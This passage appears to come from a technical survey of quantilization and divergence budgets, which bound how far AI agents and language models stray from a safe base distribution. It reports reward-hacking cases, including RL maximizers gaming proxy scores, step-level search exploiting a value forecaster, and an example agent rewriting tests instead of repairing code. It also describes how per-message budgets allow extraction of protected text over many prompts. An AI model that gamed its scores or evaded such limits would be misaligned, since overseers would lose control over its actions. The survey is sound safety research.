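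Russo also proves that perfect cloning of successful runs never lowers the success rate, and describes the method as conservative. In the restart example, the clone does succeed more often, in 42% of runs. But the proof limits an average change, which gives each situation a weight according to how often successful runs reach it. Only 2.6% of the successful runs include a failed risky first attempt, compared with 15% of the clone's live runs. The measure therefore gives little weight to the situation in which the clone departs most from the base. (A clone trained on limited data would also have few examples of how to behave there.)

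A stricter filter can select for luck so strongly that performance falls. In another of Russo's examples, 99 options have widely varying results that average 0.5, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Keeping only runs above a moderately high threshold selects the reliable option. If the threshold is too high, only lucky runs of the volatile options pass, so the filter selects those options and the clone does worse than the base.

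Luck can also account for most of the gain when nobody trains a clone. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (Admoni, Ziser and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent in a survival game whose state can be copied. At intervals, the system played seven continuations of 20 steps each, kept the best one, and continued from its end. This raised the average score from 32.1 to 36.2, but in 85% of these decisions, all seven continuations began with the same action. When the researchers gave all seven the same random events, the gap between the best continuation and the average shrank by about 69%. The score fell to 31.5, no better than without selection, though this comparison used only 30 games per condition.

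Differences in the first action accounted for 3% of the variation between continuations with the stronger agent and 40% with a less decisive one, so the share due to luck depends on the agent as well as the world. In a game, the system can keep a lucky branch because the simulated state becomes the real one. Outside a simulator, it can keep only the action. In the main experiment, keeping only the action would have captured about a tenth of the gain within the 20 steps. In an exploratory comparison, Admoni and colleagues also found that selection raised the share of catastrophic games from 3.0% to 6.1%.

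### Choosing a policy before any luck is known

The fix is to rank policies by their expected utility over all the ways the world might respond, and to draw one before the run begins. In the restart example, a policy specifies what to do first and what to do if that fails.

| First attempt | Second attempt, if needed | Base probability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Risky | 0.01 | 0.75 |
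| Risky | Safe | 0.09 | 0.525 |
| Safe | Risky | 0.09 | 0.525 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.81 | 0.0975 |

A quantilizer with q = 0.181 keeps the first policy and nearly all of the two tied for second. It succeeds 54% of the time and makes "risky, fail, risky" 5.5 times as likely as it is under the base.

The ratio bound still holds because the world's responses depend only on what the agent does. A given policy therefore produces each run with the same probability whether the quantilizer or the base drew it. The quantilizer draws each policy at most 1/q times as often as the base does, so, summing over all the policies that could produce a run, the run is at most 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base. The same bound holds for any event, such as two risky attempts in one run.

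The policy quantilizer also succeeds more often than the clone. Of the successful runs, 46% used only the safe option and succeeded by luck, and the clone imitates those too. Russo gives an extreme case in which two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and the base takes each equally often. Imitating the successes raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. A quantilizer over policies with q = 0.5 always takes the better option, so it succeeds 50.5% of the time.

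Each random seed turns a language model into a deterministic policy, provided the computation is reproducible. The seed determines the random numbers the sampler uses to pick tokens, so once it is fixed, the next token depends only on the history. The model then has a definite response to every reply the computer might give. Drawing a new seed for each run and keeping it throughout gives the base model's ordinary behavior.

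To select among these policies, the designer draws n seeds, runs each one m times in a simulator that varies the world's chance events, and then does the live run with the seed that had the best average result. This takes n × m simulated runs. With 100 runs per seed, the estimated success rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 75% from 52.5% but not 55% from 52.5%. Selecting the best of 100 seeds this way takes 10,000 simulated runs, compared with 100 for filtering runs by their results.

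Errors in the simulator make the selection less useful, but they don't weaken the ratio bound, which doesn't depend on the scores. Even one simulated run per seed is safe in this sense. In the restart example, we could draw seeds until one succeeds in simulation and then use that seed live, with fresh luck:

| Method | Live success rate | "Risky, fail, risky", compared with the base |
|---|---|---|
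| Base | 18% | 1 |
| Clone of the successful runs | 42% | 15.9 |
| A seed that succeeded once in simulation | 35% | 4.1 |
| Quantilizer over policies, q = 0.181 | 54% | 5.5 |

But the agent has to keep its policy for the whole run. If it selects a new seed after each reply, it is chaining choices again, and the limits multiply.

The same base can also correspond to different collections of policies. Suppose the agent has only one attempt, and first sees one of ten equally common error codes that have no bearing on the fix. If the sampler uses the same random number whichever code appears, a tenth of the policies always take the risky option, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 succeeds 50% of the time. If it uses a separate random number for each code, most policies take the risky option for no more than two of the codes, and the quantilizer succeeds only 18% of the time. The ratio bound is 10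 in both cases. The quantilizer therefore does better under the same bound when each policy behaves consistently in situations that differ only in irrelevant ways. A language model's seed won't always ensure this consistency.

### Limiting visits to states

In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy developed a version of quantilization for agents in a finite Markov decision process. In this standard model, the world is always in one of a fixed set of states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty of zero or more. The designer knows only that the base policy's average penalty is at most 1.

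Write Z(s) for the share of time an agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The designer wants the policy with the best worst case, when an adversary may choose any penalties that satisfy the condition. The adversary does most damage by putting the whole penalty on the state that the agent visits most disproportionately. The worst case for a policy is therefore

expected reward − η × max over s of Z(s)/Z_base(s),

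where η is the weight of one unit of penalty against one unit of reward. This is a ratio bound on how often the agent visits each state, with a price attached in place of a fixed limit.

The agent can't choose its visits freely, because to spend more time in one state it has to pass through others. Keeping the top fraction of anything therefore no longer gives the best policy for this problem in general. When each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, at least one best policy is stationary, meaning its choice probabilities depend only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random.

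Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows how to find such a policy exactly, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The method is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. Its variables are the shares of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. The constraints say that

- the shares are never negative and add up to 1
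- visits to each state match the arrivals from other states and from the start
- the agent never visits a state that the base never visits
- the value being maximized is no greater than the expected reward minus the penalty term for any state.

The policy then chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share divided by the total for its state. So computing such a quantilizer is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning if the designer knows the model of the world and how often the base visits each state.

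A limit on state visits can allow much more optimization than a limit on whole runs. Suppose that each use of the risky option in the restart example does the same harm, regardless of what happened before. The base uses it 0.19 times per run on average, and an agent that always uses it averages 1.5 times, so that agent does at most 7.9 times the base's expected harm. It succeeds in 75% of runs. A quantilizer over policies with the same ratio of 7.9 succeeds in only 54%, because it also has to guard against harm that depends on the combination of events in a run. For example, the sequence "risky, fail, risky" is 100 times as likely under the agent that always takes the risk as under the base.

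The difference grows with the length of the run. If an agent makes 1,000 unrelated choices and doubles the probability of the better option each time, it visits the corresponding states twice as often as the base does, but some complete runs become 2^1000 times as likely. This extends Taylor's result on independent games to cases where one choice affects the next, as long as the harm is a sum over states.

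The state must therefore include everything that matters for harm. If a hundred sales together cause a crash, the state has to record the total sold so far, and the limit then applies to reaching a dangerous total. A language model's next token can depend on anything earlier, so the safe choice is to treat the entire history as the state. Each complete run then ends in a different state, so the limit on visits becomes the limit on whole runs and the extra freedom disappears. The number of states also grows exponentially with the length of the text, so a polynomial-time method is no longer practical. Kosoy's approach needs a much shorter description of the situation that still includes everything that matters for harm.

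### Carey's experiments with human runs

Carey ran an early test of quantilizers on multi-step tasks, using three simulated environments and recordings of people doing the tasks. In each environment, the agent's score was an imperfect measure of the performance the designer wanted.

| Environment | Human runs | Score given to the agent | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly |
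| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Move forward without falling |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points, without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked whole human runs by the agent's score, kept the best fraction q, and trained a neural network on those runs to predict the human's action at each step. Carey tried several values of q, down to 0.01, and compared the quantilizers with a network trained on all the runs and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the score.

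The maximizers got high scores but performed badly by the designer's standard. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three environments. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than imitation, while milder ones hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although the paper's abstract says quantilization outperformed the baselines.

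The results do not match the theory, because only Video Pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, as the hidden part of its reward could never be positive. The poor result may be due to too little data. The best 1% of the runs was only 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, even the agent's own score showed no clear upward trend as q fell, so the networks apparently failed to reproduce the play they were trained on.

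The experiments also don't test the ratio bound. They selected runs rather than policies and then cloned them step by step, which loses the bound wherever the runs involved luck. In Hopper, the network chose among three commands for each joint, −1, 0 and 1, and the agent applied their average, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities. It could therefore apply a force of 0.3 with certainty, although no person had been able to choose that force. The results show that imitating good runs can avoid some obvious ways of gaming a score, even without a guarantee.

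### Selecting steps or whole runs for language-model agents

Recent work on coding agents compares selection at each step with selection among complete runs. A proposed step is scored before the computer replies, so a lucky reply can't raise its score, but the limits on successive steps multiply to give the limit for the whole run. Selection among complete runs may favor a run partly because the computer's replies were lucky. The ratio bound still holds if the user receives the selected result itself, such as an edited program, rather than a model trained on it.

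Zainullina and colleagues tested both methods on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real bugs in software projects. They used a separately trained model to predict the chance of success and choose among four proposed actions at each step, among complete runs, or both. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by agents built on the open model Qwen2.5-72B and on GPT-4o. The last column is calculated from the number of candidates, assuming a run of 30 steps.

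| Selection | Qwen agent | GPT-4o agent | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 22.0 | 1 |
| Best of 4 at each step | 26.8 | 27.2 | about 10^18 |
| Best of 5 runs | 27.2 | 34.0 | 5 |
| Best of 10 runs | 31.3 | not tested | 10 |
| Best of 4 at each step, then best of 5 runs | 36.5 | 40.0 | about 6 × 10^18 |
| Best of 4 at each step, then best of 10 runs | 41.7 | not tested | about 10^19 |

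Choosing among five complete runs did about as well as choosing at every step for the Qwen agent, and it had a far tighter bound. It did better for GPT-4o, but the seven-point gap on 50 problems is uncertain because the complete-run figures come from a single trial. Choosing at every step used fewer resources, because it needs only one sandbox and most of an agent's resources go to rereading its long history. The two methods worked well together, so designers who care only about success have a reason to use both.

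Step-level selection showed some sign of exploiting the forecaster, because it raised the forecasts for runs that went on to fail. Zainullina and colleagues describe this as a degree of "value hacking" and suggest retraining the forecaster on runs that the search produces. With their forecaster, using more than eight candidates per step brought no further gain, but results from selecting among complete runs were still improving at the largest numbers they tried.

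Bhandari and colleagues tested step-level selection with newer models on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 long command-line tasks. A stronger language model read the proposed actions and chose the one most likely to make progress. With four candidates, the success rate rose from 47.5% to 52.8% for Qwen3.6-35B and from 73.3% to 77.9% for the larger K2-Horizon. With eight, it rose to 55.2% for Qwen3.6-35B but fell to 76.7% for K2-Horizon. The agents needed 40% to 50% fewer turns but generated 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens in total. The study didn't compare this method with selecting among complete runs.

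K2-Horizon averaged 41 turns per run. With four candidates per turn, the ratio bound over 41 turns is about 5 × 10^24, so it offers no protection against rare disasters. Ordinary behavior still seems to have improved. A language model judged runs on 36 of the harder tasks and found much less repetition of failed commands in the selected runs. It flagged risky actions in 10% of Qwen's unselected runs and about 3% of its selected runs, compared with 3% and about 4% for K2-Horizon. Neither difference in risky actions was statistically significant. Any safety benefit would come from the judgment of the model that chose the actions, since the bound would have allowed far worse behavior.

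## Sharing one divergence budget over many tokens

A designer can set one divergence limit for the whole message and let the tokens share it, instead of giving each token its own full limit. Splitting this budget evenly would leave most of it unused, so the designer instead subtracts only the divergence each token uses.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) implements a method of this kind to stop language models from copying protected text. It combines a safe model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, with a much larger strong model that may have memorized copyrighted books. The safe model serves as the base distribution. There is no utility score, because the aim is to write as much like the strong model as the budget allows.

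The guarantee is a form of near access-freeness, which Vyas and colleagues define as a limit on how far a model may diverge, on any prompt, from a safe model that never had access to the protected work.

### How the budget works

The designer chooses an allowance k per token and a maximum length of T tokens, so the total budget is K = kT. He and colleagues set T to 200. They measure divergence in nats, which use natural logarithms, so each nat of max divergence lets a probability grow by a factor of about 2.72. The system then works as follows:

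1. It compares the two models on the prompt. For each prompt token, it takes the logarithm of the strong model's probability divided by the safe model's, and it averages the five largest positive values. It deducts this average from the budget.
2. At token t, it sets the allowance to kt, minus the deduction, minus everything spent so far. If the result is negative, the allowance is zero.
3. If the strong model's KL divergence from the safe model fits within the allowance, it uses the strong model's probabilities unchanged. Otherwise it gives each token y a weight of safe(y)^(1−w) × strong(y)^w, with the largest w that fits, and rescales the weights to sum to 1.
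4. It draws a token and charges the account for the divergence it actually used.

The blend in step 3 is a weighted geometric mean of the safe and strong models' distributions. He et al. prove that, of all distributions within the allowance, it is the closest to the strong model in KL divergence. It is also a tilt of the safe model, where the score is the log ratio of the strong model's probability to the safe model's.

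The deduction makes the system more cautious when the prompt looks memorized, such as the opening of a famous novel. It applies to the first few tokens because most copying began there in the paper's tests.

Suppose the system writes "The capital is Ouagadougou." as five tokens, with k = 1 and a deduction of 1.5. The divergences in the second column are invented.

| Token | Strong model's divergence from the safe one | Allowance | Spent | Total spent |
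|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| capital | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| is | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ouagadougou | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| . | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 |

The system takes the first token from the safe model alone because the deduction exceeds the first allowance. The models diverge little on the next two tokens, so the system uses the strong model and carries the unused budget forward. This helps cover the larger divergence at the city's name, which only the strong model predicts.

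If the name has a probability of 0.9 under the strong model and 0.02 under the safe one, and we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the largest weight that fits the budget is w = 0.79. The name then gets 0.02^0.21 × 0.9^0.79 = 0.40 and the alternative gets 0.98^0.21 × 0.1^0.79 = 0.16, so after rescaling the name has a probability of 0.71. With a fixed allowance of 1 nat and nothing carried over from earlier tokens, its probability would have been only 0.43.

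### Why the limits add up

A message's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. The KL divergence of the message is therefore the total of the KL divergences at its tokens, averaged over the messages the system writes.

The accounting limits that total after every possible history. At token t, the system can spend at most what remains of kt after the deduction and earlier spending, so the new total can't exceed kt minus the deduction. (If the deduction is larger than kt, the total is still zero.) At the last token, the limit is K minus the deduction, which is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 in the example. This limit holds for every message, so it also holds for the average.

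The message therefore has one limit, although the system never looks ahead or compares complete drafts. But the system uses up the budget wherever the two models' predictions differ, whether or not the difference matters to the result. As He and colleagues acknowledge, choosing each token this way may miss the best distribution over whole messages.

### Limiting the average or the largest ratio

The main version of Anchored Decoding limits the KL divergence, which does not bound the probability ratio. In the example, the city's name became about 36 times as likely as under the safe model (0.71/0.02). A limit of 3.5 nats on the max divergence would have allowed a factor of at most 33 for the whole message.

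He and colleagues also give a max-divergence version. It multiplies all the strong model's probabilities by one constant and caps each at e^a times the safe model's probability, where a is the allowance. The constant is chosen so that the results sum to 1. At each token, the method deducts the largest log ratio from the budget. Any message is then at most e^K times as likely as under the safe model, the same ratio bound as for a quantilizer with q = e^(−K).

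With an allowance of 2.2, the max-divergence version would give the city's name a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.71 under the KL version. The difference is far larger for rare disasters. If the safe model causes a disaster once in a million messages, a max-divergence budget of 3.5 nats limits the risk to 33 in a million, while a KL budget of the same size allows up to 30%.

He and colleagues compared the KL and max-divergence versions on their main pair of models. At a given reduction in copying, the max-divergence version produced more fluent text but fewer correct facts, probably because a rare fact often depends on one token to which the safe model assigns very low probability. They kept the KL version as their default because courts judge copying by overall similarity rather than by a single improbable token. A designer worried about rare disasters cares more about the single improbable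 token.

The same experiments tested the other parts of the design. Results got worse when the deduction was removed, or when it was averaged over the whole prompt instead of the five most suspicious tokens. A fixed allowance with no carryover also did worse than the full method, as did making the whole budget available from the start.

### Results on copying

He et al. tested six pairs of models, combining three strong models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout) with two safe ones (TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B). They prompted the models with passages from 16 copyrighted novels and used six measures of overlap to track how much of the original text was reproduced. Since any two English texts overlap a little, they measured how much of the gap between the strong and safe models each method closed.

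Anchored Decoding closed up to 75% of the gap while keeping most of the strong model's quality. For the main pair, Llama 3.1 70B with TinyComma, the best settings that closed at least 75% of the gap scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, and 53% of the claims in generated biographies were accurate. TinyComma alone scored 3.0 and 9%. The best competing method that closed as much of the gap scored 3.77 and 44%. Generating text with both models took only about 1.1 times as long as with the strong model alone, because the safe model is so small.

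### Bytes as a smaller unit

Only the main pair shares a vocabulary. In each of the other pairs, the two models split text into different tokens, so their next-token probabilities can't be compared directly. For these pairs, He and colleagues used bytes instead. An English token is about four bytes long, and a byte has only 256 possible values.

The system finds the probability of the next byte by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could continue the text with that byte, allowing for the different ways the text so far could divide into tokens. This reproduces each model's distribution over text exactly. The rest of the method stays the same, with a maximum of 800 bytes instead of 200 tokens. Comma 7B with Llama 3.1 70B reached a fluency of 4.23 and an accuracy of 52% at the 75% level, so working in bytes did not prevent good results.

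If a quantilizer that keeps the top 90% at each choice switched from tokens to bytes, it would have four times as many limits to multiply together. A shared budget avoids this if the designer fixes the total, but keeping the same k, the budget per choice, would make the total four times as large.

### When the budget is too large to promise anything

A fixed allowance per token also makes the total budget grow with the length of the text. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) shows that if the safe model gives a passage a probability of e^(−S), a budget of S nats or more allows the system to write that passage every time. This holds for KL divergence, max divergence and every divergence in the family between them.

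At k = 3, a setting from the original work, the budget for 200 tokens is 600 nats. The median test passage of 64 tokens has an S of about 205. The budget exceeded S for all 758 passages, so it provided no guarantee for any of them.

In practice the method protects against copying better than it guarantees. In tests with models trained to memorize passages, copying began only when k reached between 0.88 and 1.17 times the passage's S per token. Copying the typical passage takes about 3.2 nats per token, while imitating a strong model on ordinary prompts takes about 0.86. An allowance between the two slows down copying and leaves ordinary writing almost unchanged.

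That protection works only when copying uses a lot of the divergence budget for many tokens in a row. A short harmful output can need much less. A command with a base probability of one in a million needs only 13.8 nats, which the system could accumulate over a few sentences. Vijayavallabh found a similar weakness with short protected quotations, 69.8% of which leaked at k = 10.

Smaller budgets give a real guarantee but may leave little room for improvement. At k = 0.5, the KL budget of 100 nats limits the chance of reproducing a typical 50-token stretch to 63%. In Vijayavallabh's main test, a language model judged the resulting text no better than the safe model's own. Choosing the best of 64 complete drafts from the safe model improved the text, and it uses only log 64, or 4.16 nats, of divergence at any length. With the sampling settings from the original work, the two methods tied when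 the strong model was small, and choosing among drafts still did better when it was large.

But the 64 drafts took about 22 times as much computing on a server running only the safe model, and they can't contain knowledge the safe model lacks. On trivia questions, choosing among drafts got 19% right. The budget method got 62% right, but only with k = 20, which let it use the strong model unchanged.

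### A new message starts a new budget

Anchored Decoding starts a new budget for every message. An agent that writes 40 messages of 200 tokens at k = 0.5 can use 100 nats on each, or 4,000 in total. The deduction doesn't solve this, because it depends on the five most suspicious tokens in the prompt and not on how much of the budget earlier messages used.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* proves that a near access-free model can let a user recover a protected work word for word by sending a fixed series of prompts. The model it constructs reveals as many bits of its training data per prompt as the limit allows. Selecting whole drafts only delays the problem. At 4.16 nats per message, the total for best-of-64 can stay below the S of a typical 50-token stretch for 38 messages.

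A related difficulty arises in reinforcement learning for long-running models. One copy of a model writes the responses while the trainer updates another, and the training is reliable only if the copies remain similar. Standard methods check this token by token. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated how large the error in the estimated improvement could be for a response of 4,096 tokens if the KL divergence never exceeds 0.0001 at any token and the largest possible reward is 1. The classical upper bound on the error is 1,677. Their tighter bound is 4.1, which is still above the largest possible reward.

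They also explain that ignoring the tokens that exceed the limit doesn't help, because this changes what the model learns from but leaves the two copies just as far apart. Their method instead discards the whole response if any token exceeds the limit. A response that passes is evidence that the copies are close, but doesn't prove it for histories that never occurred.

*Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets a divergence budget for entire sessions of a coding agent. Before each token, the method either divides the remaining budget equally among the tokens that could still follow or uses weights to reserve more for later turns and tool calls. With 3.5 nats in the five-token example, the equal split would allow 1.25 nats for the city's name instead of 2.2, because it spreads unused budget over all the remaining tokens.

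The paper distinguishes one session staying within the budget from a guarantee, which requires essentially every session the original model could produce to do so. In the experiments, 91.3% of sessions stayed within the budget for the smaller model and 89.6% for the larger one, so neither model met this requirement. Anchored Decoding doesn't have this problem within a message, because it calculates the allowance and adjusts the probabilities before drawing each token, whatever the history.

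The session budget also uses a different measure, total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. The experiments set the budget at 0.5. Even if every session met that limit, the probability of a disaster could rise from one in a million to 50%.

### What a budget for a whole agent run would require

An agent would need a single account that runs from its first message to its last and covers everything that can influence the run, including hidden reasoning, retries and messages between agents. Li and colleagues note that production coding agents also call the model in the background to summarize their history, update their memory and start sub-agents. If those calls aren't counted, the agent can exceed its budget without any record of it.

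The base distribution would have to cover complete runs in the same environment. The computer's replies still use none of the divergence budget, but the safe model has to be able to do the job. It must also be safe on average over its own complete runs, which is hard to check if it rarely finishes one.

The designer would have to set the total budget according to the risk they can accept, not the length of the run. Suppose the safe model causes a disaster in one run in a million and the designer will accept one in 10,000. The max divergence for the whole run can then be at most log 100, or 4.6 nats. Freely imitating the strong model uses 0.86 nats per token, so the budget would cover about five tokens in a run of perhaps 8,000.

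Carrying the allowance forward doesn't solve this problem. Vijayavallabh proves that the average number of tokens with a KL divergence above ε is at most K/ε. With a budget of 4.6 nats, an average of at most 46 tokens per run could differ from the safe model by more than 0.1 nats. The system would have to save its budget for the few tokens that decide the outcome, which requires the kind of forecast that makes token-by-token selection difficult. Each token would use less of the budget if the safe model were closer in ability to the strong one. He et al. found that their method lost less quality when the safe model was stronger.

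The designer also has to decide what happens when the divergence budget runs out. Anchored Decoding falls back on the safe model, which preserves the guarantee. In an agent run, the safe model, which is weaker, would then have to continue a half-finished task from a history it might never have reached by itself. The ratio bound accounts for this danger if the safe model's average risk includes such histories, but the task may still be left unfinished. Stopping to ask a person could be better, provided the designer allows for the harm a half-finished task can do.

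## What counts as human-plausible at each level

All of these limits compare an agent with a base distribution that should describe what people would do. What counts as human-plausible depends on whether the agent chooses tokens, messages or whole trajectories, because a trajectory made entirely of ordinary steps may be one that nobody would ever complete.

### Ordinary steps in an extraordinary run

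Suppose a person working on a stubborn bug carries on with probability 0.9 at each step, and otherwise stops or asks for help. A reviewer who looked at any single step would see nothing strange in carrying on. But the probability of carrying on for 300 steps in a row is 0.9^300, or about 2 in 10^14, so in practice no person would do it. If carrying on always ranks first, a quantilizer that keeps the top 90% at each step produces this run every time.

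A base model with access to the full history already accounts for this. It may assign a probability of 0.9 to continuing at every step, but these probabilities multiply, so runs sampled from it stop about as early as a person would. If people become more likely to give up after many failures, the model can learn that too.

This no longer holds if the system cuts or summarizes the history. Suppose a command always fails, and people retry it with probability 0.9 after the first failure, 0.5 after the second and 0.1 after each later one. The probability that a person retries ten times in a row is then 4.5 in a billion. If the model's input includes only the latest failure, its best prediction is the average retry rate over all failures, which is 58%. It then retries ten times in a row about once in 220 runs, a million times as often as people do.

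Each of this model's predictions is as accurate as its input allows. A quantilizer built on the model still satisfies its ratio bound, but the bound is relative to runs unlike anything people do. Agents that summarize their own history to save space run this risk, since a summary such as "tried restarting the service" may leave out how many times the agent tried. A designer could detect the problem by comparing the base's complete runs with people's, but not by testing its predictions one at a time.

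### Small differences add up

The same thing happens when a model's probabilities differ slightly from people's. Suppose the model's KL divergence from human writing is 0.01 nats per token. A 20-token sentence then gives, on average, 0.2 nats of evidence that the model wrote it, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. Over 5,000 tokens, the average total is 50 nats, a factor of about 5 × 10^21.

The difference is hard to detect in short texts because of random variation. If the log ratios of the tokens are small and roughly independent, their total has a standard deviation of about 0.6 nats after 20 tokens, three times its average. After 5,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 10 nats, a fifth of the average.

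*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) derives how much text an AI-text detector needs. The required length grows with the inverse square of the per-token difference between human and AI text, so halving the difference quadruples the length. By the paper's formula, an ideal detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts would need about 310 tokens to catch the text in our example 80% of the time. With 20 tokens, it would catch it about 16% of the time.

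Real detectors don't have exact access to either distribution. Janga and Zhan tested three of them on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, with machine text from two open models. At the same false-alarm rate of about 5%, the best detector caught 10.5% of the machine texts at 10 tokens and 59% at 200 tokens, the longest length tested.

A long text can look more human on average while still containing more total evidence that a machine wrote it, so two studies that seem to point the other way don't conflict with the arithmetic. *Beyond checkmate* (2025) found that the long middle sections of AI texts looked more human in style than the short introductions and conclusions, but the middle differed more from human writing when the study compared sections of equal length. By one measure in *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*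 (2026), human and machine texts differ most when they are short, but that measure describes how well each text separates good detectors from bad ones.

A quantilizer's learned base can therefore exceed the designer's limit before any selection takes place. At 0.01 nats per token, the base uses up the 4.6 nats allowed for the whole agent run in the previous section within 460 tokens.

However, the total doesn't show whether the difference matters. A slight tendency to use extra commas could account for all 50 nats, while a disaster that the model causes in 1% of runs might add only a fraction of a nat.

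### How model text drifts from human text

The difference per token doesn't stay constant either. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported that a model's uncertainty about the next word, measured by entropy, rises as the model writes more. A well-calibrated model's uncertainty would stay level.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested whether this still happens in larger models. They gave base models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters the start of an encyclopedia article, a story or a program, and had them write up to 1,024 tokens. The models' average surprisal per token stayed level or fell slightly over the course of human text, but their uncertainty kept rising over the course of their own text. For articles and stories, it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones, while for programs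 the larger models did moderately better.

Their explanation is that a model occasionally writes something it rarely saw in training, which becomes part of the history, and the model then has little training data to guide what it writes next. Human language has so many rare words and ideas that more training data reduces the problem very slowly. Cao and colleagues calculate that at a rate typical of their results for ordinary text, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

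Late in a long text, a base model spreads its probability over continuations that people would seldom write, so a quantilizer that selects there may pick one of them. Lowering the temperature reduces the uncertainty, as does instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests. But Cao and colleagues found that both also make the model worse at predicting human text, because it gives too little probability to some of the things people write. The largest tuned models had become less uncertain than they should be. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that text from two commercial and academic model services had lower entropy per word than a collection of American English. A designer who reduces the base model's uncertainty to avoid implausible continuations therefore also loses some of the range of human writing.

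Very long texts by models and people also differ in structure. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compared stories by four GPT models with mostly older books of similar length from Project Gutenberg. The GPT-5 stories averaged about 600,000 characters. The paper measured how quickly the variety of passages grows with their length, which depends on how much a text reuses earlier phrases. Human books averaged about the same rate whatever the length of the book, but the models' rate rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, ending well above the human average. On a simpler measure, based on the longest repeated passage, GPT-5 was close to the human average. A model can therefore match people on one test of a whole text and fail another, even if its sentences read well.

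### Testing simulated people by action and by session

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the same question on shoppers' actions rather than text, using 31,865 real Amazon sessions containing 230,965 actions. Given a shopper's actual history, the best model without special training predicted the exact next action 11.9% of the time. A much smaller model trained on such sessions reached 17.3%. The scoring was strict because the model had to name the exact product or search term.

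The untrained models often kept shopping, or bought something, when the real person closed the window. Only 14% of the real sessions ended in a purchase. Small errors in the probability of stopping at each step compound over a run. If people stop with probability 0.1 at each step and a model stops with probability 0.05, the model is 15 times as likely as a person to be still going after 50 steps. Lu and colleagues predicted the outcome of each session from its true history, so their scores don't include this compounding.

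Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested both levels in *UserArena*. They first measured how well simulators predicted the next action in real sessions, then let the simulators shop freely and compared the complete sessions with real ones. The table shows four simulators built on the same small language model. The last column compares how often simulated and real sessions end in a purchase, a full cart, only browsing or a forced stop, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

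| Simulator | Next action correct (%) | Error in average session length (actions) | Mismatch in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimUSER | 16.8 | 9.3 | 0.07 |
| STA | 29.0 | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| Customer-R1 | 31.1 | 2.9 | 0.28 |
| OPTD | 32.0 | 1.7 | 0.04 |

Customer-R1 and OPTD predict single actions almost equally well, but Customer-R1 gets the proportions of session outcomes wrong. SimUSER is much worse at predicting single actions and matching session length, yet it matches the proportions of outcomes better than Customer-R1 does. When the online store changed how it ranked products, OPTD reproduced 71% of the real effect on clicks and Customer-R1 reproduced 19%. GPT-6 Sol, a far more capable general model, overestimated the effect by more than half.

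Matching the population doesn't show that any one session is believable. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as changing their goals or telling them to accept broken work. Four earlier evaluation methods each caught at most six of the faults, and some overall scores went up when the simulated users accepted broken work. The researchers then compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, measuring how well each ranked agents, behaved like users in general, and kept to a particular user's goals and manner. No simulator was best on all three measures.

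A designer who wants to trust a base over whole runs would need all of these checks, because a base that accepts broken work too readily could pass tests of single steps and of averages. A quantilizer could then select for that weakness.

### Drawing an author

A language model learns from text by many authors. Drawing a whole message from it is rather like drawing an author at random and letting that author write the message. Writing token by token gives the same result if the model has the full history, because each token makes some authors more likely and others less so:

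P(next token | history) = Σ P(author | history) × P(next token | history, author),

where the sum runs over all possible authors. As the history grows, it usually narrows down the author, which leaves less variety for later choices.

Conditioning the base on the history can limit the damage from chaining choices. Suppose an agent has to fix three similar bugs in one run, and every programmer uses the same approach each time. With q = 0.2 on the first bug, the agent rewrites the tests 5% of the time and makes a real repair 95% of the time, as in the first example. The base then gives the approach in the history a probability of 1 for the other two bugs, so further selection has no effect and no run becomes more than 5 times as likely as under the base.

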